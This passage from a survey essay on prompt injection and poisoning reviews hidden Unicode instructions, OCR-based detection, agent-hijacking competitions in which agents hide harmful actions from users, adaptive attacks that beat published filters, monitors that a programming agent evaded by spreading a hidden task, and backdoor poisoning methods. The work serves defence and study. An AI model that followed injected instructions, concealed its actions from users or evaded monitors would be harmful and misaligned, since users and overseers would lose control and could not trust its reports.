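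*On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (Aiersilan, Yousefi and Pless, 2026) reports a very different result from a tool for catching students who paste an assignment into a chatbot and hand in the answer. The tool uses Unicode Tags to hide an instruction in the assignment that tells the model to add a reminder about academic integrity and a fixed code word to its reply. In tests that ended on 31 July 2026 and gave no decoding hints, Claude, Gemini and Grok models added the code word in all twelve trials. The latest GPT-5 models never did, probably because OpenAI removes the Unicode Tags before the models receive them.

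The two experiments got different results for Claude, perhaps because their hidden instructions asked for different things. Graves's instruction contradicted the visible question, and a model had to leave out the correct answer to count as complying. The classroom instruction only asked for something extra, so the model could satisfy both the student and the teacher. Aiersilan and colleagues also used the public chat products, which may have had tools that Graves's models lacked in the runs without Python. If the first explanation is right, the 1.1% rate underestimates compliance with attacks that leave the user's task intact, such as adding a recipient to an email.

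In a further test on 5 August, Aiersilan and colleagues added a visible request asking for an answer without any reminder, extra line or code word. Grok 4.5 still included the code word in five of six trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro in all six, but the smaller Gemini 3.6 Flash never did. Telling the model to ignore instructions inside the pasted text worked much better, with each model including the code word at most once. The samples are tiny, but they suggest that a user who knows about the danger can greatly reduce it with one sentence.

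Claude Opus 5, a newer model, went further and began its reply by warning that the message contained hidden characters with instructions, which it had not followed. This is worse for an attacker than being ignored, because the attempt to hide the instruction from the user exposes it. The hidden characters survived in Word documents, PDFs, Gmail, Outlook and Slack, but not in posts on X.

### Comparing the page with the file

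A detector can also look for differences between the text a model reads and the text a person sees. Murray built PhantomLint to find hidden instructions in PDFs and web pages, however the attacker hid them. It first divides a document into blocks of text and searches each block for passages similar in meaning to any of ten suspicious phrases, such as a request for a positive review. If it finds one, it renders that part of the page as an image and reads the image with OCR.

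Let $T$ be the words that the file contains in a block, $O$ the words that OCR can read in the image, and $S$ the suspicious words. PhantomLint raises an alarm if

$$S \cap (T \setminus O) \neq \varnothing,$$

meaning that at least some of the suspicious words are missing from the image. A paper about prompt injection may quote many attacks in plain view, so suspicious wording alone would cause false alarms. The comparison also has to cover a small area, because otherwise OCR might find a visible copy of the hidden words elsewhere on the page.

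OCR was sometimes better than a person at reading faint text, such as almost-white letters on a white page, so PhantomLint would have treated that text as visible. Murray therefore had the program blur low-contrast areas before reading them.

PhantomLint detected the hidden text in all 26 documents that Murray made to test different hiding methods. It also detected at least part of the hidden instruction in all 113 real documents that contained one, and did not flag six documents with visible instructions. Many of the 113 were CVs with hidden instructions to recommend the candidate. At least one academic paper had a hidden instruction meant to catch reviewers who used a language model, by making the model include a particular phrase.

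The perfect score on real documents is weaker evidence than it seems, because Murray found most of them by searching Google for phrases that attackers were known to use, and several of these phrases match or closely resemble ones on PhantomLint's own list. An attacker who worded the same request unusually might get past the first step, and the program would then never compare the page with the file. Encoded text would probably get past it too, since the list is in ordinary English. PhantomLint also checks only text that belongs to a page, so it would probably miss an instruction in a metadata field.

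The evidence on false alarms is better. Murray ran PhantomLint on all 3,257 available papers from the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, and it flagged three, a false-positive rate of about 0.09%. OCR errors caused all three. The organisers had earlier reported hidden instructions in some accepted papers, yet PhantomLint found none. The authors may have removed them before publication, or PhantomLint may have missed them. The experiment can't show which, so it doesn't measure how often PhantomLint misses attacks.

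PhantomLint took an average of 68 seconds per paper on a laptop, or about two and a half days for all of the conference's papers. That is fast enough for a conference that has weeks to review submissions, but far too slow for a mail server.

The OCR defence in *Bad Characters* discards everything that OCR can't read from the image, so it doesn't need a list of phrases. But any OCR error then changes what the model receives, even in a harmless document. PhantomLint leaves the document unchanged, so its errors matter only when they cause a false alarm or a missed attack.

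### What people notice

These experiments provide little direct evidence about human readers. *Bad Characters* bases its claim that the alterations are imperceptible largely on the rules for displaying text. Murray judged whether instructions were hidden by opening the documents in a single program, Apple's Preview. This approach is reasonable for characters that display nothing, since nobody can see them. It is weaker for methods that leave a visible trace, such as look-alike characters in an unusual font, speckle in a resized photograph, or the extra gap in Gibney's email.

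*Text Processing Like Humans Do* found that look-alike characters affected people only mildly or not at all, while language systems performed substantially worse. This shows that people can still read the text, which is what a spammer needs. It doesn't show that they fail to notice anything odd, since a reader can understand a sentence and still wonder why one letter has an accent.

A person who misses the hidden text may still notice signs of the attack in the model's reply. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how often attacks could avoid leaving such signs. The company Gray Swan AI ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to make an agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the final reply. The organisers reasoned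 that users tend to read only that reply, because the record of an agent's actions is too long and complex to check.

In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to look for urgent emails. The attacker controls the text of one marketing email and has to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit that message from its summary. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored the reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as whether it revealed the attack. The reply had to score at least about 7 on each criterion.

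Overall success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The second figure is the product of two others. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply passed in about 53% of those cases:

$$0.16 \times 0.53 \approx 0.085.$$

When Opus took the harmful action, its reply passed only about 24% of the time. Dividing 0.5% by 24% implies that Opus took that action in roughly 2% of attempts. Opus therefore did better in two ways, since it seldom took the harmful action and more often revealed it when it did. Other models didn't follow this pattern consistently, and Dziemian and colleagues conclude that the two abilities are partly independent.

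These percentages don't measure how often a user would be fooled. Participants saw each reply before deciding whether to submit it for scoring and could discard any that obviously revealed the attack, which probably makes concealment look more common than it was. But some scenarios also required the agent to give a false explanation, so a reply could fail without alerting anyone. The scoring model was also given the attack's goal, which a user wouldn't know, so a busy person might easily overlook a clue that the model caught. In seven of the 41 scenarios, the reply wasn't scored.

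Unlike a real outsider, the attackers could also see the whole conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how often attacks succeed in practice.

Hiding or encoding the instruction gave little advantage. Attempts that used invisible characters, encodings or hidden styling succeeded 3.4% of the time, compared with about 3.2% for all attempts. This is unsurprising, because no person in the competition inspected the incoming text, and the organisers had asked vendors to switch off their filters. The result is therefore weak evidence of how much hiding an instruction helps when a person does inspect the text.

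Controlling the reply was slightly more useful. Attempts that gave the agent an exact message for the user succeeded 3.9% of the time, compared with 3.0% for those that only ordered it to keep quiet. Participants often combined several strategies, so these averages can't isolate the effect of any one. But a ready-made message gives the agent something innocent to report, and an order to keep quiet may itself look suspicious.

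The competition tested models from 2025, most with extended reasoning switched off. When the organisers replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks, 16% worked on Gemini 3 Pro and 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gray Swan has since repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

### Victims and bystanders

Scammers used most of these tricks before anyone used them against language models. In July 2000, a fake PayPal site replaced the last letter of the company's name with a capital "I", which looks like a small "l" in many fonts. Boucher and colleagues mention extortion emails that used invisible characters in 2018, and *Fall of Giants* describes a phishing method from later that year that hid such characters in malicious links to get past Microsoft's checks.

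In each of these scams, the victim was a person who had to do something, such as enter a password or send money, so the message had to stay visible.

An indirect prompt injection can reverse this arrangement by hiding the message from the person and addressing it to the model. The person only has to carry on as usual. For example, a recruiter who gives a CV to a model doesn't need to believe anything false for the attack to work, and every visible line of the CV may be true. The result may still harm the recruiter, even though the deception targets the model.

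Hiding an instruction from people removes much of what protects them from phishing. Companies teach employees to look for odd addresses, spelling mistakes and unexpected requests. A phishing message has to ask its reader for something, but a document with an invisible instruction doesn't. The remaining clues are in the model's reply and actions.

Removing hidden text, however, works better against injection than against phishing. A program that strips invisible characters from a document before a model receives it removes any instruction written in them, without having to recognise the instruction as an attack. A mail filter that strips them from a scam can read the text properly, but still has to recognise it as a scam. Graves warns that deleting every invisible character would damage some Indian scripts and many emoji, so the program has to be selective.

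## Experiments on automated filters and monitoring

Stripping invisible characters does not stop malicious instructions written in ordinary visible words, so a filter has to recognise those instructions as an attack. Many published filters detect such attacks almost perfectly in their developers' own tests, but much less well when attackers adapt to the filter.

### Why a filter misses what the model acts on

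Sometimes the filter and the model receive different text. A company might check only the visible part of an email but give its assistant the whole HTML file, or check a long document in sections and miss an instruction that runs across two of them. These mismatches are parser differentials, like the ones in network monitors. A developer can remove most of them by running the filter last, on exactly the text that goes to the model. Differences between tokenisers are harder to remove, because the filter and the model often have different vocabularies.

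A filter can also miss an attack because it does less processing of the text than the model does. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) describes an attack on xAI's Grok by Rony Utevsky, a researcher at the security company Adversa. A web page contained an encrypted instruction and what the model needed to decrypt it. When a user asked Grok to summarize the page, it decrypted and followed the instruction, sending the user's personal data to the attacker. The researchers believe guardrails miss such attacks because they scan the text without decrypting it. Grok still leaked data in August 2026, although xAI had known of the problem since June.

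This resembles packing, except that the model does the decoding, so the attacker supplies no unpacking routine for a signature to match. A filter could still flag text that looks random, as malware detectors do with high entropy, but it would also flag harmless pages that contain encoded data. A filter that could decode whatever the model can would be the counterpart of running a packed file in an emulator, but it might need nearly as much computing time as the model. The impossibility result of Ball and colleagues concerns filters with much less. A defender may do better to check what happens after the decoding. In Utevsky's attack, the data still had to be sent to an outside address, so a rule about permitted addresses might have stopped it however the attacker had encoded the instruction.

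Small filters also miss unencoded attacks. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues, 2026) tested several lightweight filters with open-source models. The filters reduced simple attacks, but long prompts that required a lot of reasoning consistently got past them. A filter can learn the typical wording of an attack and still be unable to follow an argument through to its conclusion.

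Even a capable filter may lack the context to recognise an attack. "Please copy the accounts team on this invoice" is a normal request from a colleague but could be an attack in a stranger's document, and a filter that receives only the sentence can't tell which it is. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) identifies a common weakness in existing defences, which judge each piece of incoming text on its own without making the agent keep to the user's task.

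An attacker can exploit the same weakness by spreading an attack over several messages, each harmless on its own. OpenAI has trained its latest models to address such attacks. In *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, an article on the Chinese business site Wallstreetcn, 鲍 reports that GPT-6 uses the earlier conversation to identify risks that are hard to see in a single prompt.

### A detector that an attacker can talk to

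Some companies use a language model as the filter because it can interpret more than a small classifier can. The attacker's text then becomes part of the filter's prompt and can include claims or instructions meant for the filter.

Antivirus software doesn't have this weakness, because a sentence in a file calling the program harmless has no effect on a signature match. Attackers can still exploit bugs in how the software parses files, using a malformed file to crash it or make it run their code. The vendor can patch such a bug, but there is no faulty line of code to correct when a false statement misleads a model. Some malware already contains text addressed to the AI systems that analyze it.

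*GuardrailAgent* (2026) tested evasion of a filter built as a language-model agent. The researchers added standard prompt-injection phrases to jailbreak prompts to try to make the filter give an uncertain answer, and none worked reliably. However, the phrases were well known and did not come from a long search against this filter. In another test, a program replaced words with synonyms so that the prompts no longer resembled the filter's stored examples of jailbreaks. More prompts got past the component that uses those examples, but the system as a whole detected more of them than before. The program targeted only that component, so an attacker who optimised against the whole system would probably have done better.

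Language models did worse at protecting themselves in a longer test, reported in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026). An automated attacker made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from a model protected by nine combinations of defences, learning from its failures over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed. The only defence that did not fail was ordinary code that checked each response before it reached the user, which allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks.

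Persuasive text can't make ordinary code ignore a rule, but someone has to be able to write that rule. Here the operator could write it because they knew in advance which secrets to look for. Nobody has a comparable list of all false summaries or fraudulent payments.

### What false alarms cost

Filters for rare attacks also produce many false alarms. Suppose a company screens a million documents, of which 100 contain an attack. Its filter catches 95% of the attacks and has a false-positive rate of 1%. The number of alarms is

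$$0.95 \times 100 + 0.01 \times 999{,}900 = 95 + 9{,}999 = 10{,}094.$$

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. At five minutes per alarm, an analyst would need about 840 hours to check them all. The company could automatically block every flagged document, but that would also block about 10,000 harmless ones.

In general, if $\pi$ is the share of documents that contain an attack, $r$ the share of attacks that the filter catches, and $f$ the false-positive rate, then

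$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

When attacks are rare, the share of alarms that are real depends far more on the false-positive rate $f$ than on the detection rate $r$. Catching all 100 attacks instead of 95 would add only five real alarms. Reducing $f$ to 0.01% would leave about 100 false alarms, so nearly half of all alarms would be real. With most classifiers, though, a threshold strict enough to reduce $f$ that far also misses more attacks.

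Spam filters have an easier task because spam is common. If half of the million documents were spam, the same filter would raise 475,000 correct alarms and only 5,000 false ones. So a technique that works well on spam can be nearly unusable against prompt injection, even if its error rates stay the same.

A second filter would remove most of the false alarms if its mistakes were unrelated to the first filter's. With the same error rates, and checking only the 10,094 flagged documents, it would leave about 90 real alarms and 100 false ones. But models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes, as the transfer experiments found, and an attacker can look for inputs that both filters miss.

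### Fixed attacks and adaptive attacks

The error rates in the example are fixed, but a real filter's detection rate depends on the attacker. A static test uses a list of existing attacks, usually written for other systems. An adaptive test, like those of Carlini and Wagner, lets the attacker revise the attack to get past the defence.

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argued that researchers were relying on static tests, or on weak automated attacks that ignored how the defence worked. (Nasr also led the study of Gmail's file detector.) They retested twelve defences of four kinds:

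- Three change the prompt, for example by marking which text is trusted or by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text.
- Three train the model on examples of attacks.
- Four are separate detectors. Three of these are small classifiers based on BERT, an early language model, and the fourth is Google's Model Armor.
- Two use information that the attacker supposedly doesn't have. One of them, Data Sentinel, asks a model to repeat a secret key and ignore the document that follows. If the model fails to repeat the key, the document has probably changed what the model is doing, so the system flags it.

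Data Sentinel is an ingenious response to the problem of persuasion, because it uses the model's weakness as the alarm.

For each defence, the researchers chose the attack methods they thought most likely to work. Some were automated and others relied on people. The attack success rates originally reported for most of the defences were near zero, but most of the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. For two defences that change the prompt, the attack success rate rose from as low as 1% to above 95%. For one that trains the model, it rose from 2% to 96%.

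The table shows results for defences the researchers tested on AgentDojo, a simulated office in which an agent handles emails, calendars and messages. The static attack is a standard one that comes with AgentDojo. The first three columns of figures are for Gemini 2.5 Pro and the last is for GPT-5 Mini.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Static attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds on GPT-5 Mini |
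|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks trusted text) | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the request) | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON (runs the agent twice and compares) | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

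The results for GPT-5 Mini are the clearest evidence against static tests. The static attack never succeeded against it, even without a defence, while the adaptive attack succeeded 75% of the time. Testing a new defence on this model with only the static attack would therefore have produced a perfect score, even if the defence had no effect.

PIGuard stopped the static attack completely and did best against the adaptive one on Gemini, but with it the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without a defence. PromptGuard lowered Gemini's task completion by only two percentage points, but it also stopped very few attacks. That small drop doesn't quite fit the researchers' statement that all the detectors substantially reduced the agent's usefulness.

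Many successful attacks contained nothing obviously harmful and didn't clearly try to override the user's instructions. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the detectors couldn't have flagged these attacks, especially without context, unless they also flagged many more harmless documents. These attacks didn't need encoding because their wording already looked like normal office business.

The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. At least one participant beat each challenge. An automated attack was also tested on 29 of them and succeeded in 69%. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%, so the group's 100% success rate partly reflects how many people took part.

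Although most submissions failed, the study counted a defence as having failed if even one succeeded. MELON failed by this standard, but it may have made successful attacks much rarer. In the MELON challenge with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without the defence and 0.4% with it. This evidence is weak because the challenge used only one pair of tasks and different people may have attempted each version. On another model, attacks succeeded more often with PromptGuard than without it, probably because of who took part.

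The automated attack had help that outsiders seldom get, including the detector's confidence score. The researchers also wanted to learn whether a defence can be beaten at all, and deliberately gave the attacker plenty of computing power. Their success rates are therefore weak evidence of how often attacks succeed in practice, but much better evidence that the original near-zero rates overstated the defences' robustness. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, presented the work at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

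Later studies found gaps of different sizes between static and adaptive attacks. *Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, the 2026 paper that criticises filters for ignoring the user's task, compared the best attack of each kind on each defence. On Qwen3-4B, a small model, the average success rate was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On a Llama model, the gap was only 11.5 percentage points. *PISmith* (2026) trained an automated attacker and found no defence that stayed robust while letting the model do its work well. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li measured success rates of 0–1% when they counted only the attacker's first turn, so a test that stops after one try can make a weak defence look nearly perfect.

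A longer list of attacks doesn't necessarily help. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a large collection can contain the same attack thousands of times, and that training agents on more attacks left them easier to hijack.

### Tests by the developers

Companies that sell AI agents now publish adaptive tests too. Anthropic tested its Claude browser extension with an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment. Without safeguards, 8.0% of the attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. The extension's original safeguards reduced this to 7.6%, and improved ones reduced it to 1.4%. The improved safeguards include classifiers that scan all untrusted content before the model acts on it, so the result is decent evidence that filters can help even against an attacker who tries repeatedly. But the 1.4% is a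 share of individual attacks, so an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed in a larger share of environments. Anthropic acknowledges that even a 1% success rate is a meaningful risk.

The number of attempts can change the picture completely. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by Gray Swan in which strong attacks succeeded against the same model 4.7% of the time after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the probability of at least one success in $n$ attempts would be

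$$1 - (1 - 0.047)^n,$$

which is 38% for ten attempts and over 99% for 100. The measured rate after 100 attempts is much lower, so some targets must be far harder than others. Repetition breaks the easy ones quickly and then achieves little.

Newer models resist prompt injection better. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives an attack success rate within 15 attempts of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5, compared with 16.5% for Muse Spark, the best model from another company, and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* adds that no attack succeeded in Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios. Schneier cautions that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general, but says developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

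OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models scored too close to perfect on the commonly used robustness tests for those fixed tests to reveal much. OpenAI therefore trained a model, GPT-Red, to search for new attacks. Its October safety report, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), includes sections on prompt injection and on jailbreaks over several turns. According to 鲍, GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13% for resisting indirect injection and GPT-6 Luna scored 95.80%. OpenAI used GPT-Red for these tests and also strengthened the models with adversarial training. This makes the scores harder to interpret, because a model may resist the kind of attacker it trained against better than a new kind.

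*The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a wider gap between the results of a company's commissioned test and an outside researcher's attack. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a mode that replaces requests for the user's approval with an automatic safety check. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test the mode's resistance to prompt injection. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and measured an attack success rate of 0.00%. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed a targeted attack that succeeded roughly 60 to 80% of the time in a small sample.

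Both results can be correct. Zero successes in 720 runs is good evidence about those 72 scenarios, but repeating each one ten times adds little information about other scenarios. Rehberger's sample was small and he needed only one method that worked, so his rate isn't an estimate of the average risk either.

Independent tests make it easier to compare companies. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports Gray Swan's December 2026 results for indirect injection. Within 15 attacks, the success rate was 2.3% against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an Nvidia model that anyone can download and run. A customer's choice of model can therefore matter more than most of the filters in the table above.

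### How defenders respond

Few defenders now claim that a filter can stop every attack. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares prompt injection to online scams and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company aims to keep making attacks harder to carry out. Google similarly says its layers of protection push attackers towards methods that need more resources or are easier to identify.

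In *The Attacker Moves Second*, the automated attack needed a median of 13 queries for its first success against Gemini 2.5 Pro without a defence. It needed 46 with PIGuard and between 14 and 30 with the other defences. These medians exclude scenarios in which the attack never succeeded. A program that can query a private copy of the system can easily make 46 attempts, but an attacker who has to send 46 emails to a real company risks alerting the security staff with each one.

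How much effort an attack takes also depends on the attacker's skill. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the results of a public competition in November 2026 with 4,508 participants and 5.7 million attempts. About 2.8% of attempts succeeded. Only 1,179 participants, roughly a quarter, had any success, so the defences stopped most people but not the more capable or persistent ones.

Another response is to combine several filters. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, using requests for help with catastrophic harm. Conventional attacks never succeeded against the layered filters, but an attack designed for the layers succeeded 71% of the time. Nasr and colleagues also found that stacking detectors did not solve the problem, but they still recommend detectors as one layer because they are easy to deploy and block unsophisticated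 attacks. Signatures play roughly the same role in antivirus software, where they catch known malware with little effort and other methods are needed for new malware.

The most promising response is to limit the damage an attack can do even if it goes unrecognised. OpenAI recommends that users keep its browser agent logged out of websites where possible, give it narrow tasks, and check carefully when it asks them to confirm a purchase or an email. An agent that isn't logged in to the user's bank can't make a transfer there, however persuasive the injected text is. Confirmation is weaker protection because users may approve requests out of habit.

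Some systems go further and make the agent plan all its actions before it reads any untrusted text. The text can then affect the contents of an answer but can't add a new action. Nasr and colleagues left these systems out of their main tests because the attacks were guaranteed to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. They point out that the approach suits only some tasks. For example, an agent can't plan how to follow the instructions in a colleague's email before reading them.

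### Looking for the search before the attack

Adaptive attackers need many attempts, so a defender can look for them. Researchers developed this idea for image classifiers. An attacker who has no access to a model's gradients can submit an image, submit a slightly changed copy, and use the difference between the model's outputs to decide what to change next. Repeating this produces a long series of nearly identical images, which ordinary users seldom send.

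*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), by Chen, Carlini and Wagner, describes a detector that stores past queries. A neural network $E$ converts each image into a list of numbers, so that images that look alike get similar lists. For a new image $x$, the detector finds the $k$ most similar earlier images $x_1, \dots, x_k$ and raises an alarm if their average distance is below a threshold $\tau$:

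$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \lVert E(x) - E(x_i) \rVert_2 < \tau.$$

The researchers set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the classifier's training images if they arrived in random order. A service with a million ordinary queries a day would get about 1,000 false alarms a day if its users' images were as varied as the training images.

*Blacklight* (2020) criticises this detector for being slow and for clearing its history after each detection, so that it caught only a small proportion of an attacker's queries and someone with several accounts could continue the attack. Blacklight compares short codes computed from overlapping pieces of each query, which is much faster. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), such defences reduced the success rates of leading attacks to as low as 0%.

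Those results, too, came mostly from attackers who were not trying to evade the monitor. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) reports that comparing individual queries is less robust against adaptive attackers and can produce false alarms when harmless queries are alike. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of stills from a security camera, which look almost the same for hours. It also describes a detector that looks for accounts with many queries close to the point where the classifier's decision changes, since attackers tend to work there. However, the attack may be almost finished by the time an attacker has sent enough of these queries to be noticed.

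These monitors can count only the queries that reach them. An attacker who develops the attack on a substitute model, as in the transfer experiments, may need to send the real system only one query.

Monitoring a language model's users is harder still, because related requests may not look alike. A user can divide a harmful project into questions that many honest people also ask, then combine the answers elsewhere. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) tested a monitor that looks for clusters of harmful requests across many separate conversations. The monitor reduced misuse, but divided requests could still often escape it.

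Giving a monitor more history may not be enough to catch an attack. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes an experiment in which a programming agent spread a hidden task over several proposed changes to a company's code. Monitors that just received more of the history missed the task, and the only monitor that caught it kept a running record of suspicious signs.

Such a record works only if the defender knows which requests belong together. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that a monitor which must rarely block honest users can't reliably stop a persistent attacker with many unconnected accounts, unless the service has further evidence, such as reliable links between accounts, or makes new accounts costly. Defenders against low-and-slow password guessing can count failed logins across all accounts without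 knowing who is behind them. This helps because a failed login is suspicious in itself, whereas a divided request may contain no comparable failure.

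## Experiments on hiding an attack in training data, model weights or tools

Filters and query monitors check inputs to a running system. An attacker can avoid both by planting the attack earlier, in the training data, the finished model, or a tool that an agent uses. The attack then has to get past other checks, such as human review of the training data, testing of the model before release, and scans of software packages.

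### Training images with correct labels

*Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) presents a way to poison the labelled examples a classifier learns from, using images whose labels are correct. Checking the labels would therefore not reveal the attack, as it would if the attacker had added a photograph of a fish labelled "dog".

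The attacker first chooses a target, such as one particular photograph of a fish that the finished classifier should call a dog. The attacker then takes an ordinary photograph of a dog, the base, and alters it slightly until the network represents it almost as it represents the target. Let $f(x)$ be the numbers that the network computes for an image $x$ just before its final layer. With target $t$ and base $b$, the poisoned image is

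$$p = \arg\min_x \; \lVert f(x) - f(t) \rVert_2^2 + \beta \lVert x - b \rVert_2^2.$$

The first term pulls the poison towards the target in the network's representation. The second keeps the poison looking like the base, so a reviewer sees a dog and approves the label. The weight $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms. During training, the classifier moves its boundary so that the poison falls on the dog side, and the target, which has nearly the same representation, tends to end up there too.

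The attacker doesn't have to alter the target input, so the attack works on inputs the attacker can't control. Shafahi and colleagues give the example of a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's emails. The retailer can't edit those emails but may be able to poison the filter's training data just by emailing people at the organisation that uses the filter.

In the main experiment, the researchers retrained only the last layer of a pretrained network, using 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish. A single poisoned image was enough for the attack to succeed in all 1,099 trials. Accuracy on other images fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points, from 99.5%, so a routine accuracy check would not reveal the attack.

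The attack succeeded every time largely because the researchers retrained only the last layer, which had 2,048 weights to adjust and only 1,801 examples to fit. It could therefore fit every example exactly, including the poison. When they retrained every layer of a smaller network, a single poisoned image no longer worked, because the early layers learned to distinguish the poison from the target. Using about 50 poisoned images, each with a faint copy of the target blended in, succeeded up to 60% of the time.

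The attacker also needed to know the network's weights. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, 2019) presented poisons that work on networks the attacker has never seen. *MetaPoison* (2020) extended clean-label attacks to networks that the victim trains from scratch.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) traces today's backdoor attacks to a 2006 method of corrupting what a detector learns from. The attacker used deliberate noise to mislead programs that wrote signatures for computer worms.

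### A few hundred documents

Language models learn mostly from web text, which has no labels and is too large for anyone to read. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of this text, which would be an unrealistic amount for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

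Each poisoned document began with an extract from ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 of them into the training data and measured perplexity, a number that rises as text becomes less predictable. They considered the attack successful if perplexity increased by more than 50 after the trigger.

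The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested, raising perplexity by more than 200. The effect was no weaker in the largest models, although they had trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

At that percentage, a human reviewer is unlikely to find a poisoned document. The model trained on about 260 billion tokens. If the documents averaged 1,000 tokens each, roughly one in a million was poisoned, and someone who read 10,000 of them at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing even one poisoned document.

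A program would do better, because several hundred random tokens in a row are easy to detect. The experiment therefore measures how much poisoned data an attack needs, and gives little evidence of how well an attacker could hide that data from an automated filter. It also tested a very simple behaviour, which the researchers chose because they could measure it without further training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a review of hidden attacks on agents, cautions that the result doesn't prove 250 documents could teach a much larger model to steal data.

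Souly and colleagues also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data for two other behaviours: switching from English to German after the trigger, and complying with harmful requests, which they taught an 8-billion-parameter model during fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset). Continued training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had spread the poisoned examples through the training data.

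### Poisoned examples that don't stand out

A defender who suspects that a dataset has been poisoned can train a model on it and examine how the model represents each example. In many backdoor attacks on image classifiers, the attacker adds a small pattern to pictures of various things and labels them all "cat". The model learns to react strongly to the pattern and ignore the rest of the picture. The real cats and the poisoned images labelled "cat" then form separate clusters in the model's representations, and the defender can delete the poisoned cluster.

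Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, confirmed that this separation occurs in a wide range of attacks, then designed attacks that suppress it. They add the pattern to a set of images but leave some of them with their correct labels. If $y$ is an image's true category, $t$ the attacker's target category and $\eta$ the share left alone, the label is

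$$\text{label} = \begin{cases} t & \text{with probability } 1-\eta, \\ y & \text{with probability } \eta. \end{cases}$$

The network can no longer classify an image by the pattern alone, because the pattern sometimes appears on images with a different label. It has to combine the pattern with the rest of the picture, so its internal representations of the poisoned images are less alike. This also weakens the backdoor, so Qi and colleagues use faint or partial versions of the pattern in the training data and the full version in the later attack. Different training images get different parts of the pattern, which makes the representations even less alike. Similarly, the copies of a polymorphic virus share no feature that a defender could look for.

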